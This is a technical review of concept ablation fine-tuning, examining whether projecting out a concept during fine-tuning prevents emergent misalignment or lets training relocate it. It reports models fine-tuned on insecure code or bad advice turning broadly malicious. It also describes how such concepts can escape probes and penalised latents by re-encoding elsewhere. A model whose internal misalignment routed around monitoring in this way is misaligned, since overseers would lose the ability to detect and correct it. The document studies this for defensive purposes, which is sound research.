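# Whether concept ablation fine-tuning removes a concept or moves it to other directions

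## What concept ablation fine-tuning does, and what it would mean for a concept to move

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) is a way to fine-tune a language model while keeping it from learning an unwanted lesson from the data. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller, more specific dataset. Before fine-tuning, the developers find the part of the model's internal state that varies with the unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, they delete that part every time the model processes a piece of training text. They stop deleting it once fine-tuning ends. Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that it cut one kind of misbehaviour roughly tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter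 coding model.

The cause of such a drop is less clear. CAFT deletes a few directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, and training adjusts the weights in whatever way lowers the error with the directions that remain. The fine-tuned model may never have learned the concept, or it may have learned it in a form that the deletion does not affect. In the second case, a monitor trained on the deleted directions could miss it.

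### Activations and concept directions

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector at a given point in the stack is an activation. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 48 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers per token.

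A concept direction is a vector in this space along which activations vary with a concept. One common way to get such a direction is the difference of means: average the activations with the concept, average those without it, and subtract. Drake and Eberstadt do this with responses that a judge model rated misaligned and responses that it rated aligned. The catch is that the subtraction keeps everything that differs between the two piles, including topic and style. Nadaf uses a tighter contrast, in which the model reads exactly the same response twice, once after a prompt that presents the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that presents the same speaker as careful. The words cancel, and what is left has to do with who is supposed to be speaking. (Nadaf then keeps the leading components of many such differences, up to four per layer, instead of a single mean.)

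*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) restates the CAFT procedure, which starts by comparing a model's activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the differences vary most. A person or a second model then reads the passages that activate each component most strongly and decides which components represent the unwanted concept. In their own version, Riché and colleagues kept the top five components at each of three layers and showed a judge model the 20 passages that most strongly activated each end of each component. They ablated a component if the judge rated either end at least 70 out of 100 for relevance. If no component at a layer passed, they ablated nothing at that layer.

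The other variant of CAFT picks its directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Each entry (a "latent") has its own direction in the residual stream, and the developers interpret latents the same way they interpret components. In *BLOCK-EM*, where the smallest dictionaries have more than 60,000 latents, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) go beyond interpreting latents. They add a latent's direction to a healthy model to see whether misbehaviour appears, and subtract it from a misaligned model to see whether misbehaviour decreases. Their training method then penalises growth in the selected latents. It is related to CAFT but is not a version of it, because it involves no projection.

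### The projection

Suppose the developers have chosen k directions. They make them perpendicular to one another and of unit length, and stack them as the columns of a matrix A. The ablation multiplies every activation h by

P = I − AAᵀ

which is the same as replacing h with h − A(Aᵀh). With a single unit direction v this reduces to h − (v·h)v: measure how far h extends along v, and subtract that much of v.

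For an activation h = (3, 1) and a direction v = (0.6, 0.8), the extent of h along v is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08) from h leaves (1.44, −1.08), which is perpendicular to v. Starting from h + v = (3.6, 1.8) gives the same result, so two activations that differ only along v become identical. A difference along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), is unchanged.

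The projection removes half of a two-dimensional space but very little of the space in a real model. Nadaf removes at most four of the 5,120 dimensions at each chosen layer.

### One training step

The step begins with a forward pass on a batch of training text. At each chosen layer, an inserted function (a "hook") applies P to the activation of every token. Nadaf does this at layers 18, 24 and 30. Riché and colleagues also use three layers spread over the depth of the network, which they describe as the original configuration. The model then predicts the training text, and the loss measures its error as in ordinary fine-tuning. CAFT adds no term to the loss, so there is no penalty strength to tune.

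CAFT applies the projection only at the three layers with hooks. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which ablates a single direction in an already trained 80-layer model, applies the projection at all 80 layers because later layers can write the deleted component back after an ablation at one layer. In CAFT, a layer between two hooks can likewise write along v, and another layer can read it there, as long as the result passes the next hook in some other direction. After the last hook, layers can use v without restriction.

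The backward pass then computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each activation or weight changed slightly. The gradient also passes through the hook, where it is multiplied by P again because P is symmetric. If the gradient just after the hook is (1, 2), the gradient just before it is (−0.32, 0.24), which is again perpendicular to v. The layers below therefore get no gradient information through the hook about whether more or less of v would have helped. They still get the usual information about every other direction, and the argument for relocation starts from this.

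Last, the optimiser changes the trainable weights. Most of the experiments here use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. Under plain gradient descent, the update to the last weight matrix before a hook has no component along v on its output side. Common optimisers rescale each weight's gradient separately, which can reintroduce a small component along v. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, checked for this leak in their own method, which projects the weight gradients instead of the activations. On average, the final update aligned with the forbidden direction 49 times less than in an unrestricted run. A leak in CAFT would arise in the same way, but its size would have to be measured separately.

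### After training the projection comes off

Riché and colleagues write that the original method uses the ablation only during training and removes it at deployment, and Drake and Eberstadt describe the original evaluation as running without it. Nadaf removes the ablation hooks before generating evaluation text, so that the measured rates reflect what the weights learned while the subspace was missing.

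With the hooks off during evaluation, every direction is available again, so a low rate of misbehaviour is evidence about the weights. If the hooks stayed on, a low rate might just mean that the projection was blocking the misbehaviour. A concept that had moved outside the ablated subspace would work with the hooks on or off.

CAFT does not permanently delete anything. Whatever the pretrained model encoded along v is present again at deployment, where it combines with new weights that were trained without it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that ablation removes a representation unconditionally, even where the model needs it for the task. This is a fair objection to the training run, where the model has to learn the task without the representation, but it does not apply to the deployed model. CAFT could "remove" a concept only in the sense of stopping fine-tuning from building anything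 new on it.

### The two problems it is meant for

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In the standard case, published by Jan Betley and colleagues in 2025, the training set is 6,000 ordinary coding requests answered with code that contains security holes, such as openings for SQL injection. No comment in the code mentions the flaw. The fine-tuned model then gives malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Nadaf reports that 20 percent of its answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a pre-registered set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect went away, so insecure code alone does not produce it. A common explanation is that training makes the model more inclined to answer as a malicious character in general.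 In that case, CAFT would need to ablate the directions for that character, and the model could still learn the coding habit.

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but that the model should not rely on. In the Waterbirds dataset, a standard test, an image classifier has to tell water birds from land birds, and the background usually matches the bird. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses a perfectly confounded version, in which the background matches the bird in every training image. A classifier that looks only at the background gets every training image right but fails on a duck in a forest. The training labels fit the bird and the background equally well, so a preference for the bird has to come from something else, such as ablating the background direction.

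Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat both problems as one. In their account, the way the data were collected ties an incidental property to the task, and the model learns the two together during fine-tuning. They built an intermediate case from 3,407 Reddit documents on personal finance, 70 percent of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. After fine-tuning on these, a small Qwen model's probability of a right-leaning answer on topics such as immigration and gun control rose from 0.336 to 0.473. The shared account is useful, but the cases differ in how directly the unwanted concept helps the model fit the training data. The background alone predicts every Waterbirds label, whereas the insecure-code data contain no malicious answers about history or ethics.

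### What could have happened to the concept

Most of the evidence on where a concept went comes from probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a concept from a model's activations. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the activation's numbers with a threshold, so its weights define a direction. A nonlinear probe can also use squares and products of those numbers, or a small network. Refitting a probe means retraining it on the current, changed model. A successful probe shows that the layer encodes the concept, but not whether the model uses it. For example, Fel and colleagues describe a résumé screener that represents an applicant's gender without basing its score on it.

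They also say that when training works against an internal reading of a concept, the concept can drift to another direction, persist as a nonlinear code, or disappear from the layer. For CAFT, two more possibilities belong on this list, and in both the concept has not moved.

CAFT aims to keep the model from learning to use the concept during fine-tuning, which does not require the concept to be absent. A model that never answers as a villain can still recognise one in a novel, and its existing encoding of villainy should survive fine-tuning mostly intact. But a model that learned very little of anything in fine-tuning would look the same on a misbehaviour test. Riché and colleagues point out that setting the learning rate to zero also prevents emergent misalignment, so a claim that the model never learned to use the concept needs evidence that it did learn the task.

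From here on, relocation means that training rebuilds a usable encoding of the ablated concept outside the ablated subspace. In the simple version, linear re-encoding, layers below the hook start to encode the concept along a new direction w, perpendicular to v, and layers above the hook learn to use w. A newly fitted linear probe detects this encoding, but a probe restricted to v does not.

The concept can instead end up in a nonlinear code. In a toy case, two coordinates are each +1 or −1 equally often, and they agree when the concept is present and disagree when it is absent. Each coordinate averages zero in both conditions, and no weighted sum ranks "present" above "absent" more than half the time, but their product separates the conditions perfectly. Fel and colleagues found on Waterbirds that projecting a concept out can leave broadly similar information, which a quadratic probe recovers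 from how coordinates vary together.

Erasure means that the layer no longer encodes the concept in any form that the tested probes can read. A different probe might still read it, and a later layer may compute the concept again from other information. Erasure would be an unexpected result of CAFT. The hooks set the component along v to zero while they are on, but no term in the loss trains the weights to stop producing it. If the probes still could not read the concept with the hooks off, that would be a side effect of training on the task.

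Finally, the concept may have occupied several directions before training began, with the ablation covering only some of them. Part of this is estimation error. Suppose (3, 1) from the earlier example is an activation with the concept and (1, 1) is the matching activation without it. Projecting out v = (0.6, 0.8) turns them into (1.44, −1.08) and (0.16, −0.12), which are still easy to tell apart because v was only roughly the right direction. Real estimates have the same problem. *From Behavior to Mechanism* fitted the same behavioural direction on two halves of its data and got a cosine similarity of 0.82 between the results. Ablating one of two such unit vectors leaves about 57 percent of the other's length, though some of that remainder is presumably sampling noise rather than part of the concept.

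There is also a hint that the concept affects the model's behavior through several routes. When Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of a model that was already misaligned, only 36 percent of the misalignment went away (95% interval 17 to 52). Nadaf leaves open whether the rest comes through other routes or the projection is just weak once the model is misaligned.

The table shows the pattern each outcome should produce. Its probes read only what lies outside the ablated subspace, and all measurements are taken with the projection off.

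| Outcome | Linear probe before fine-tuning | Linear probe refitted afterwards | Nonlinear probe afterwards | Unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Any level | About the same as before | About the same as before | Absent, with the task learned |
| Linear re-encoding | Weak | Clearly better | Also good | Present if later layers use the new direction |
| Nonlinear code | Weak | Still weak | Good | Present if later layers use the code |
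| Erasure | Any level | At chance | At chance | Absent, unless a later layer recomputes the concept |
| Several directions from the start | Already good | Still good | Good | Present if the remaining directions suffice |

Behaviour alone distinguishes very few of these rows. For example, Ustaomeroglu and Qu saw misalignment return when they trained for longer under their penalty, which they describe as consistent with rerouting through other features or layers. The return is equally consistent with training having built a new direction or an existing direction having gained influence. Distinguishing the two requires the first column, a probe reading taken outside the ablated subspace before fine-tuning starts.

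## The case that training moves an ablated concept elsewhere

Projection removes a few directions from the model's activations but does not change the training data or the loss function. If the unwanted concept helped the model fit the data, ablating it raises the error, and the concept would still help to lower it. Some of the weight changes that lower this error encode the concept in directions that the projection does not remove.

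Training can move an ablated concept elsewhere without any intent on the model's part. Fel and colleagues call this "circumvention" rather than the more common "obfuscation", which suggests a wish to conceal something. They work out the argument exactly for a small linear model, then extend it to the residual architecture that language models use.

### The gradient under a fixed projection

The input x has several wanted features and one unwanted feature, x_u. A first layer, the encoder, computes the activation z = Wx. The projection P = I − AAᵀ deletes the ablated directions, and a linear head w turns what is left into a prediction:

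ŷ = wᵀPWx

The column W_u of W encodes the unwanted feature x_u, so the activation shifts by W_u when x_u rises by 1. Before the ablation, the model is well trained and weights x_u by β_u, the coefficient that best fits the data. The ablated subspace contains W_u, so at first the projection deletes the feature completely.

Let δ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. For half the squared error, δ is just the prediction minus the target. If W_u changes by a small vector d, the prediction changes by x_u times the dot product of Pw and d. The average loss therefore changes by E(δx_u) times that dot product, where E means the average over the training data. This makes the gradient with respect to W_u equal to (Pw)E(δx_u), and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the column by

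ΔW_u = −η (Pw) E(δx_u)

The first factor, Pw, is the part of the head that remains after the projection, and it sets the direction of the change. Since AᵀP = 0, Pw has no component in the ablated subspace. The old encoding of x_u therefore receives no gradient and stays fixed, while any new encoding forms outside that subspace. The update to the head also has no component in the subspace, so the part of the head that reads the old encoding stays fixed too.

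The second factor, E(δx_u), measures how the model's errors vary with the unwanted feature. It is zero in the well-trained model, because otherwise using x_u slightly more or less would have lowered the loss. The ablation removes β_u x_u from the prediction, which leaves −β_u x_u in the error. If x_u has variance 1 and is independent of the wanted features, E(δx_u) equals −β_u. This minus sign cancels the one in the gradient step, so the first step adds ηβ_u(Pw) to the column.

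W_u does not appear on the right-hand side, so the growth rate does not depend on how much encoding already exists outside the ablated subspace. Even after a clean ablation, the new encoding starts growing from zero at full speed. Both factors are large at that point, because the head needs Pw to read the wanted features and the ablation has just added a term in x_u to the errors. Fel and colleagues also tilt the ablated direction slightly away from the true one, so some of the feature leaks through. The leak means that rebuilding starts above zero, but it barely changes the speed, so a more accurate estimate of the concept direction would not slow the rebuilding down.

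### One step in numbers

In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the ablated direction is v = (0.6, 0.8) and the perpendicular direction is (0.8, −0.6). The encoder writes the unwanted feature, x_u, along v and one wanted feature, x_c, along the perpendicular. The target is x_c + 0.5x_u, so β_u is 0.5. The trained head is (0.8, −0.6) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.1, −0.2), which predicts the target perfectly.

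The projection leaves only the wanted part of the head, Pw = (0.8, −0.6), which has length 1. The prediction drops to x_c, and the error is −0.5x_u. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step adds 0.1 × 0.5 × (0.8, −0.6) = (0.04, −0.03) to W_u. The new encoding has size 0.05, and the column becomes (0.64, 0.77), whose component along v is still 1. The prediction is now x_c + 0.05x_u, so one step has restored a tenth of the lost reliance on the unwanted feature.

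The next step is a little smaller because the error has shrunk. If the head stays fixed, each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so a little over half of the reliance has returned after seven steps and about 90 percent after 22.

When Fel and colleagues trained a two-layer linear model this way, the correlation between the unwanted feature and a coordinate of the projected activation rose from 0.02 just after the ablation to 0.61 at the end of training.

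The activation is measured after the projection, because that is what the head receives during training. CAFT removes the projection when training ends. In the example, the old route through v still has its coefficient of 0.5, because neither the encoding nor the way the head uses it has changed. Once the new route has also reached 0.5, removing the projection gives a total of 1.0, twice what the data support. This starting point is harsher than CAFT's usual one, because CAFT normally begins before the model has learned to use the concept for the new task. If the head doesn't use v at the start, it still doesn't after training, so only the new route acts at deployment, but at full strength.

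### Why the new encoding mixes with wanted features

The same calculation applies to every column of W. In a given step, each column moves along Pw by an amount that depends on how the errors vary with that column's feature. The whole update is a column vector times a row vector, which is a rank-one matrix, so a LoRA adapter of any rank can represent it.

Because the features share a direction, the unwanted feature returns mixed with wanted ones. In the example, x_c and x_u had separate directions before the ablation. After one step, the projected activation is (x_c + 0.05x_u) × (0.8, −0.6), so the head receives a single number that combines both features. A second projection along this direction would delete x_c as well as x_u.

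A two-dimensional example exaggerates the problem because there are no other directions to use. Fel and colleagues tested it in a small residual network with a 32-dimensional stream, six wanted features and one unwanted one. They trained the network for 10,000 steps, applied a fixed one-dimensional projection between its two nonlinear blocks, and trained it for another 6,000 steps, using five random seeds. The best possible accuracy on the task was 79.2 percent, or 60.8 percent without the unwanted feature.

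By step 100 after the ablation, a refitted linear probe predicted the unwanted feature perfectly from the projected stream, and the network had returned to the best possible accuracy. The researchers then computed a new direction for the feature and deleted that as well. During the first 1,000 steps, this second deletion reduced accuracy to between 42 and 56 percent, below what a model could achieve with the wanted features alone, so it must have damaged some of those features too. Late in training it did less damage, leaving accuracy at 57 to 60 percent. The head continued to change after the initial rebuilding, and the wanted and unwanted directions slowly separated.

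The result of this experiment depended heavily on which direction the researchers ablated. They used the direction of covariance between the stream and the feature, which is the counterpart of a difference of means for a continuous feature. They also tried the weight vector of a least-squares probe, which many people would consider just as natural a choice. After they projected that vector out, a linear probe could still read the feature perfectly and accuracy stayed at 79 percent, so there was nothing to rebuild. If the components or latents ablated in a CAFT run similarly fail to remove the concept, anyone who only probes the model after training could mistake this for relocation.

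### Residual networks

A language model has many blocks below the projection, and each adds its output to the residual stream. Write the stream after block i as

r_i = r_{i−1} + f_i(r_{i−1})

and put the projection after block j. Call everything above it F, so that the prediction is F(Pr_j). To find the gradient for block i, start from the error δ and work backwards. The signal first passes through F, which multiplies it by the gradient ∇F, and then through the projection. At that point it is δP∇F, which has no component in the ablated subspace. It then travels down through the blocks between j and i. Each of these multiplies it by the transpose of I + J, where J describes how that block's output responds to its input.

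For two intermediate blocks, the product is (I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁. The expansion includes the identity for any number of blocks, because the residual stream carries every vector forward unchanged as well as through the blocks. So every block below the projection receives the signal δP∇F plus other terms. This only requires that blocks add their outputs directly to the stream.

How a block responds to the signal depends on its inputs. Attention and feed-forward blocks end in a linear map. If the network above the projection is approximately linear, with an effective head w, the identity term pushes this map to write along Pw whatever part of its input varies with the model's errors. Right after an ablation, the errors vary with the unwanted feature, so every block whose internal values carry some trace of the feature is pushed to write it along the same new direction, Pw. The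 strength of this push again does not depend on how much of the feature is already written there.

The old encoding is also less fixed than in the two-layer model. Only the output map of the last block before the projection has an exactly frozen component in the ablated subspace. An earlier block can keep writing the concept along v, or learn to write more of it, if a later block before the projection reads v and writes the result outside the ablated subspace. Attention can also bring the feature in from another token.

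The derivation predicts a push on every earlier block, but not how much each one moves. Fel and colleagues support it with one observation from a real language model. When they trained a model on human-preference-style data while penalising its reliance on a sycophancy direction, the weights changed mostly in the few layers just below the penalised one. This fits the derivation, but a more even spread would fit equally well, because the signal reaches every earlier block.

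### How much a short run matters

The linear model can be solved for how much of the concept comes back by a given time, which matters because fine-tuning runs are short. The amount depends on how closely the unwanted feature correlates with the wanted ones. If they are correlated, training can recover the lost accuracy by rebuilding the unwanted feature or by putting more weight on the wanted features that partly substitute for it. Training does both at first, but over a longer period it shifts the weight back to the unwanted feature.

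Fel and colleagues calculate the effect of stopping training when the wanted features are compensating most. If the unwanted feature has a correlation of 0.95 with the wanted ones, only about 2 percent of the loss caused by the ablation remains at that point, and the model relies on the unwanted feature about 53 percent as much as before. If the features are uncorrelated, the model has already recovered about 86 percent of its reliance when the same loss remains. They conclude that such interventions suit fine-tuning better than pretraining. This comparison seems right, but even with the high correlation, about half of the reliance has returned by the time the loss is almost normal. The calculation also assumes that the features have equal, fixed learning rates, which the researchers describe as close to the worst case for stopping early.

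### Trained models under a penalty

The evidence from larger models comes mainly from penalties, which add a term to the loss when the model uses or expresses a concept but don't edit the activations. Fel and colleagues trained an image encoder on the perfectly confounded Waterbirds data and penalized reliance on the original background direction. The background's difference of means moved steadily away from that direction during training, whereas it barely moved without a penalty. Despite this drift, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose, and the classifier relied less on the background than an ordinary one does.

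Their sycophancy experiment gave a similar result. The original direction became slightly worse at distinguishing sycophantic answers from others. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a sycophantic answer above a non-sycophantic one, fell from 0.981 to 0.931. A refitted linear probe still separated the two perfectly throughout. The part of the sycophancy encoding outside the original direction grew in the first steps, then levelled off while still smaller than the part along it. Sycophantic behaviour did not increase. The new part was also almost perpendicular to what the model was learning from the preference data, with a cosine similarity below 0.043. This is evidence against extending the prediction about mixing with wanted features to large models, at least under this penalty.

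Neither case shows the unwanted behaviour coming back, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu do show this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned the model on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice, which also made it misaligned on unrelated questions, and penalised 20 sparse-autoencoder latents at layer 20 of 32. For each latent, the penalty is proportional to the square of any movement in the harmful direction from its value in a frozen copy of the original model. For example, if a latent linked to misbehaviour rose from 1.0 to 1.5, it would add 0.25 times the penalty strength, while a fall to 0.5 would add nothing.

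After one pass through the data (an epoch), ordinary fine-tuning gave 40 percent misaligned answers on held-out questions. A penalty strength of 1,000 cut this to 21 percent, and a strength of 100,000 cut it to 2.8 percent but made 12 percent of answers incoherent. At a strength of 3,000, about 32 percent of answers were misaligned after two epochs. The longer runs used a different learning-rate schedule, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but misalignment also rose within the longer runs. It returned even though the penalty term stayed near zero throughout and the 20 latents remained suppressed.

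One possible explanation is that the latents had changed meaning, so the penalty applied to the wrong thing. The researchers found that the autoencoder still reconstructed layer-20 activations well, but this is weak evidence against that explanation, because an autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately even if later layers have begun to use some latents differently.

Another possible explanation is that the layers above the penalty learned the misbehaviour by themselves. Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32 and trained only those below. Misalignment still returned, so it did not require changes in the upper layers. For each token the misaligned model generated, they then replaced its entire layer-20 activation with the one the original model would have produced from the same text. Misaligned answers fell to zero, with no incoherent answers and 2 percent refusals, even though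 every later layer kept its fine-tuned weights. The signal responsible must therefore pass through layer 20. But the replacement changes every direction at once, so this experiment does not show which directions carried the signal.

They favour the remaining explanation, that the 20 latents did not cover all the directions at layer 20 that can produce misalignment, and that training used the others. When they repeated their search on the misaligned model, they found 20 new latents with some control over misbehaviour. The new latents averaged 14 points on the add-and-subtract tests described earlier, compared with 24 for the old ones. Penalising a combined set of 100 latents from both searches kept misalignment lower at every stage of the longer runs. Some of that improvement may come simply from penalising more latents, since larger sets generally suppressed more misalignment.

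Part of the score comes from the original model, before any fine-tuning. If adding a latent to that model produces misbehaviour, its later layers must already respond to that direction. So some of the alternative directions may have been able to affect behaviour from the start, with fine-tuning only making the model use them more. The linear theory predicts something very close to this, since it places the new encoding in directions that later layers already read. Neither the theory nor the experiment settles how much of the concept those directions encoded before fine-tuning.

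### From the toy to CAFT

As its strength goes to infinity, a penalty on the activation along v forces that component to zero, just as a projection does. A penalty on the head's sensitivity to v instead lets the component remain and removes the head's dependence on it. Penalties and projections are therefore not interchangeable, although Fel and colleagues find that all three methods give the same training dynamics when the head is linear.

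A penalty of finite strength on activations differs from a projection because it sends a gradient into the weights that write along v, pushing them to write less. A projection sends no such gradient. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty applies only to growth beyond the original model, so later layers can still use the activation that was already there during training. In CAFT, those layers train with v removed. Misalignment returned in the second epoch, which is good evidence that fine-tuning can restore a behaviour while the constrained features' activations stay low, but much weaker evidence about how readily this would happen under CAFT.

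A continuous constraint also differs from a one-time edit. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the weights of a model that was already misaligned, and the tendency survived all of them. After the sharpest edit, about 97 percent of the structure that carried the misalignment formed again inside the subspace the edit had cleared. Nothing kept that subspace empty, so the concept could return without moving elsewhere. The linear result applies when a projection blocks the old location on every forward pass.

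The two-layer model also builds in some favourable conditions. It starts with a separate, perpendicular direction for every feature, as a stand-in for what pretraining provides. A two-layer linear network trained from small random weights would put every feature in the same direction, leaving no separate concept to ablate. Because the model is linear, it can rebuild the concept only in a form that a linear probe can read. Networks with nonlinear layers can also rebuild it in forms that a linear probe can't read, which becomes important when researchers repeat the ablation during training.

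The most important assumption for CAFT is that, on the training data, the errors that remain under the projection vary with the concept. If they do not, E(δx_u) is zero and the formula gives no growth. Fel and colleagues' toy model meets this assumption because its labels depend directly on the unwanted feature. The usual training sets for emergent misalignment contain no examples of the broader misbehaviour, so it is far from obvious that the loss still favours the general character once a model can learn the narrow habit without it.

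## The case that ablation stops the concept from being learned

A language model fine-tuned on insecure code can learn to write programs with SQL injection holes without becoming more inclined to recommend crimes. Fine-tuning may bring out a malicious character only because that is the easiest way to lower the loss. If ablation blocks that way, training can lower the loss another way, and then no error remains that rebuilding the concept would correct.

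### A shortcut that training can do without

Drake and Eberstadt develop this argument for what they call the misalignment persona, the model's internal representation of a speaker who means harm. The model already has a direction for this persona before fine-tuning, and a small weight change is enough to strengthen it. Writing insecure code while otherwise staying harmless requires a more complex change. A low-rank LoRA adapter has little capacity for that, so on their account fine-tuning strengthens the persona instead.

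They tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters of different ranks. At rank 1, 10.4 percent of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The rate fell to 7.4 percent at rank 8, 5.1 percent at rank 32 and 1.3 percent at rank 64. Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, gave about 0.3 percent. The rate stayed at or below 0.75 percent at all eight checkpoints they examined in a full fine-tuning run, so the persona did not appear early and fade later.

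It is less clear that the fully fine-tuned model learned the coding habit. At the end of training, it wrote insecure code 10.8 percent of the time, compared with 9.7 percent for a control model trained on secure examples. The two models differ a little more in their average security scores (32.0 against 37.2, where higher is safer), but this gap is still small, so it is weak evidence that the model built a dedicated solution.

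They also measured how the training loss changes when they push the activations slightly toward the persona. Before fine-tuning, the slope on insecure code was −0.52, so moving toward the persona lowered the loss, while a random direction had a slope of about zero. After full fine-tuning, the persona's slope was −0.004, which fits the idea that the persona was no longer useful to the model. However, the starting slope on secure code was −0.37, so most of the persona's apparent usefulness was unrelated to security holes.

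If fine-tuning projects out the persona from the start, the model would therefore be under some pressure at first to rebuild it in other directions, and that pressure would fade as the model learned the task by other means. The outcome depends on whether the model rebuilds the persona faster than it learns the task another way. The model can learn to use the original directions quickly because its later layers already respond to them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026) compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning and found several "misaligned persona" features, one of which controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. A new encoding would take longer to learn unless the later layers also respond to other directions, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu's second set of latents suggests they sometimes do.

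In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found that misalignment appeared late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. This fits the shortcut account poorly, because a shortcut should show up early. Their results do support the more important premise, that a model can learn the narrow task without the persona. Only 2 of the 12 open models they fine-tuned became misaligned consistently across random seeds. But if misalignment grows after the task is nearly learned, something in continued training still favours it, and could do so under a projection too.

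### Holding the persona out of a fine-tuning run

The strongest result for this view comes from Nadaf, who extracted a persona subspace from the untouched Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and saved it before running any of the fine-tunes in the comparison. The subspace already strongly affected behaviour. When Nadaf added its leading direction to the untouched model's activations at 15 percent of their typical length, 0.3 percent of answers were misaligned. At 30 percent of the typical length, 45.4 percent were misaligned. A random vector of the same size produced no misaligned answers at either strength.

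Nadaf then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on risky financial advice under three conditions, with three random seeds for each. One condition had no projection, one projected out the persona subspace, and one projected out a random subspace of the same rank at the same layers. Each finished model gave 50 answers to each of eight standard questions and 4 answers to each of 75 others. Across the three seeds, this gave 2,100 answers per condition. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

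The share of misaligned answers was 27.7 percent without a projection (95% interval 21.3 to 34.6), 27.5 percent with the random subspace removed, and zero with the persona subspace removed. Average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3, so the model did not reach zero by giving incoherent answers that failed the coherence test.

The projection was off while the models answered, so the zero result reflects their weights. Even if it had been on, blocking alone would be a poor explanation, because roughly two thirds of the misalignment remained when Nadaf applied the same projection to an ordinary misaligned model during generation. Having the projection on during training somehow made the difference.

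The true rate could be above zero even though the measured rate is zero. Nadaf's interval has no width because resampling a list of zeros gives only zeros. If all 2,100 answers were independent, a true rate above about 0.14 percent would be unlikely to produce all zeros. The actual upper limit is higher because answers to the same question are similar and most questions got only 12 answers across the three seeds.

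Several variations gave the same result:

- The rate was zero at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training, while the ordinary run was already at 30.0 percent after the first quarter.
- Fine-tuning on reckless advice about extreme sports gave 25.9 percent without the projection and zero with it.
- The persona subspace overlaps with a direction for the model's default assistant character. Nadaf removed this overlap from the subspace before projecting, and the rate was still zero.
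- After a second epoch the rate was 0.024 percent, compared with 25.3 percent without the projection. Given how Nadaf averages over questions, this works out as a single misaligned answer out of 700.

The second epoch matters most for relocation, because that was when misalignment returned under the BLOCK-EM penalty. Nadaf also cites a 2025 paper on persona vectors by Runjin Chen and colleagues, who penalised movement along a trait's direction and found that the model learned to represent the trait along other directions instead. Both failures involved penalties, and Nadaf thinks the hard projection is the important difference. That may be right, but the projected run also differs from them in that nobody has shown it learned its task.

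The random subspace is also a limited control. A random four-dimensional subspace holds on average less than a thousandth of the squared length of an activation in this model, and the persona subspace holds much more. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of removing this persona from the effect of removing any four dimensions that the model uses heavily. Nadaf acknowledges this and did not run a control with a subspace that the model uses as heavily as the persona subspace.

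### The same subspace in the gradient and during generation

Nadaf also tried removing the persona subspace from the weight updates rather than from the activations. Nadaf trained adapters only on the matrices that write the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks into the residual stream. At each step, a filter removed the part of the gradient that would have changed how these matrices write along the persona directions. With the filter, 26.6 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7 percent for the same adapters without it.

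The filter prevents an adapter from writing the persona directly, but the adapter can write along another direction that a frozen matrix in a later layer converts into activation along the persona directions. The projection on activations removes that component regardless of which matrix wrote it. Nadaf similarly concludes that fine-tuning writes the disposition "obliquely". If the persona does arise through this indirect route, its component should be large in the filtered model's activations, which would be easy to check.

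This null result gives some support to both sides. Training got around a block on one way of writing the persona with no drop in misalignment, which is the kind of rerouting the relocation argument predicts. But it did not get around the block on the activations. The direct way of writing the persona also has some effect, since 11.5 percent of answers were still misaligned when Nadaf kept only the part of the gradient along the persona directions.

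Removing the subspace from the activations of an already misaligned model cut its misalignment rate from 27.9 to 17.7 percent, the 36 percent reduction mentioned earlier. Removing a random subspace left the rate at 28.2 percent. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) removed far more misalignment after training. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, they took a direction from a misaligned model and re-aligned the model by ablating it. According to Nadaf, ablating this direction at every layer cut misalignment from 17 to 0.25 percent, and ablating it at one layer cut it to 4 percent.

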